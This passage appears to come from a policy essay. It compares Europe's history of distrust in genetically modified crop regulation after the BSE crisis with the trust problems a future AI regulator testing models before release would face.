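In March 1996 the British government admitted that a fatal brain disease in people was probably linked to BSE, or "mad cow disease", after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. American shipments of genetically modified soybeans began to reach Europe later that year. Campaigners attacked Monsanto, the company that developed the soybeans, and many Europeans distrusted officials who said the new food was safe. From 1998 to 2004 the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops.

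The EU set up the European Food Safety Authority in 2002, partly to restore confidence in its scientific advice. The authority later found many genetically modified crops as safe as conventional ones, but national governments still couldn't reach the majority needed to approve or reject them, and usually left the decision to the European Commission. In 2010 the Commission reviewed more than 130 research projects it had funded and concluded that modified organisms were not inherently riskier than conventionally bred plants, but the review changed little. A 2015 law let countries ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, and more than half of them did.

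The distrust reached individual scientists too. In 2014 Greenpeace and eight other groups asked the Commission's incoming president to abolish the post of chief scientific adviser. They objected to giving one person so much influence and to the advice that the adviser, biologist Anne Glover, had given on genetically modified crops. The Commission let the post lapse that year but did not say the campaign was the reason. It later appointed a panel of advisers instead.

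Distrust of an industry and its regulators therefore led to stricter rules in Europe. But those rules reflected the regulator's findings less and less. They also had a gap similar to the one in a data centre moratorium, because countries that refused to grow genetically modified crops kept importing modified soy for animal feed.

The comparison with modified crops has limits. European officials had earned some of the distrust through their handling of BSE, and many of the campaigners were environmental and consumer groups that didn't claim to speak for a single, virtuous people. Most experts considered the approved crops safe, and campaigners could win while ignoring that consensus. Many prominent AI researchers, however, want stricter rules than the industry does, and campaigners for AI safety get much of their evidence from scientists.

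An AI regulator would also need the public to trust both its approvals and its refusals. If people thought billionaires controlled the regulator, its approval of a model would not reassure them. A company whose model failed a test could also campaign against the decision if people saw the regulator's staff as another unelected elite. Sanders and Bannon both want the government to test AI before release. For this to work, they would sometimes have to tell their supporters to trust a federal official who had just approved a model from Elon Musk's company.
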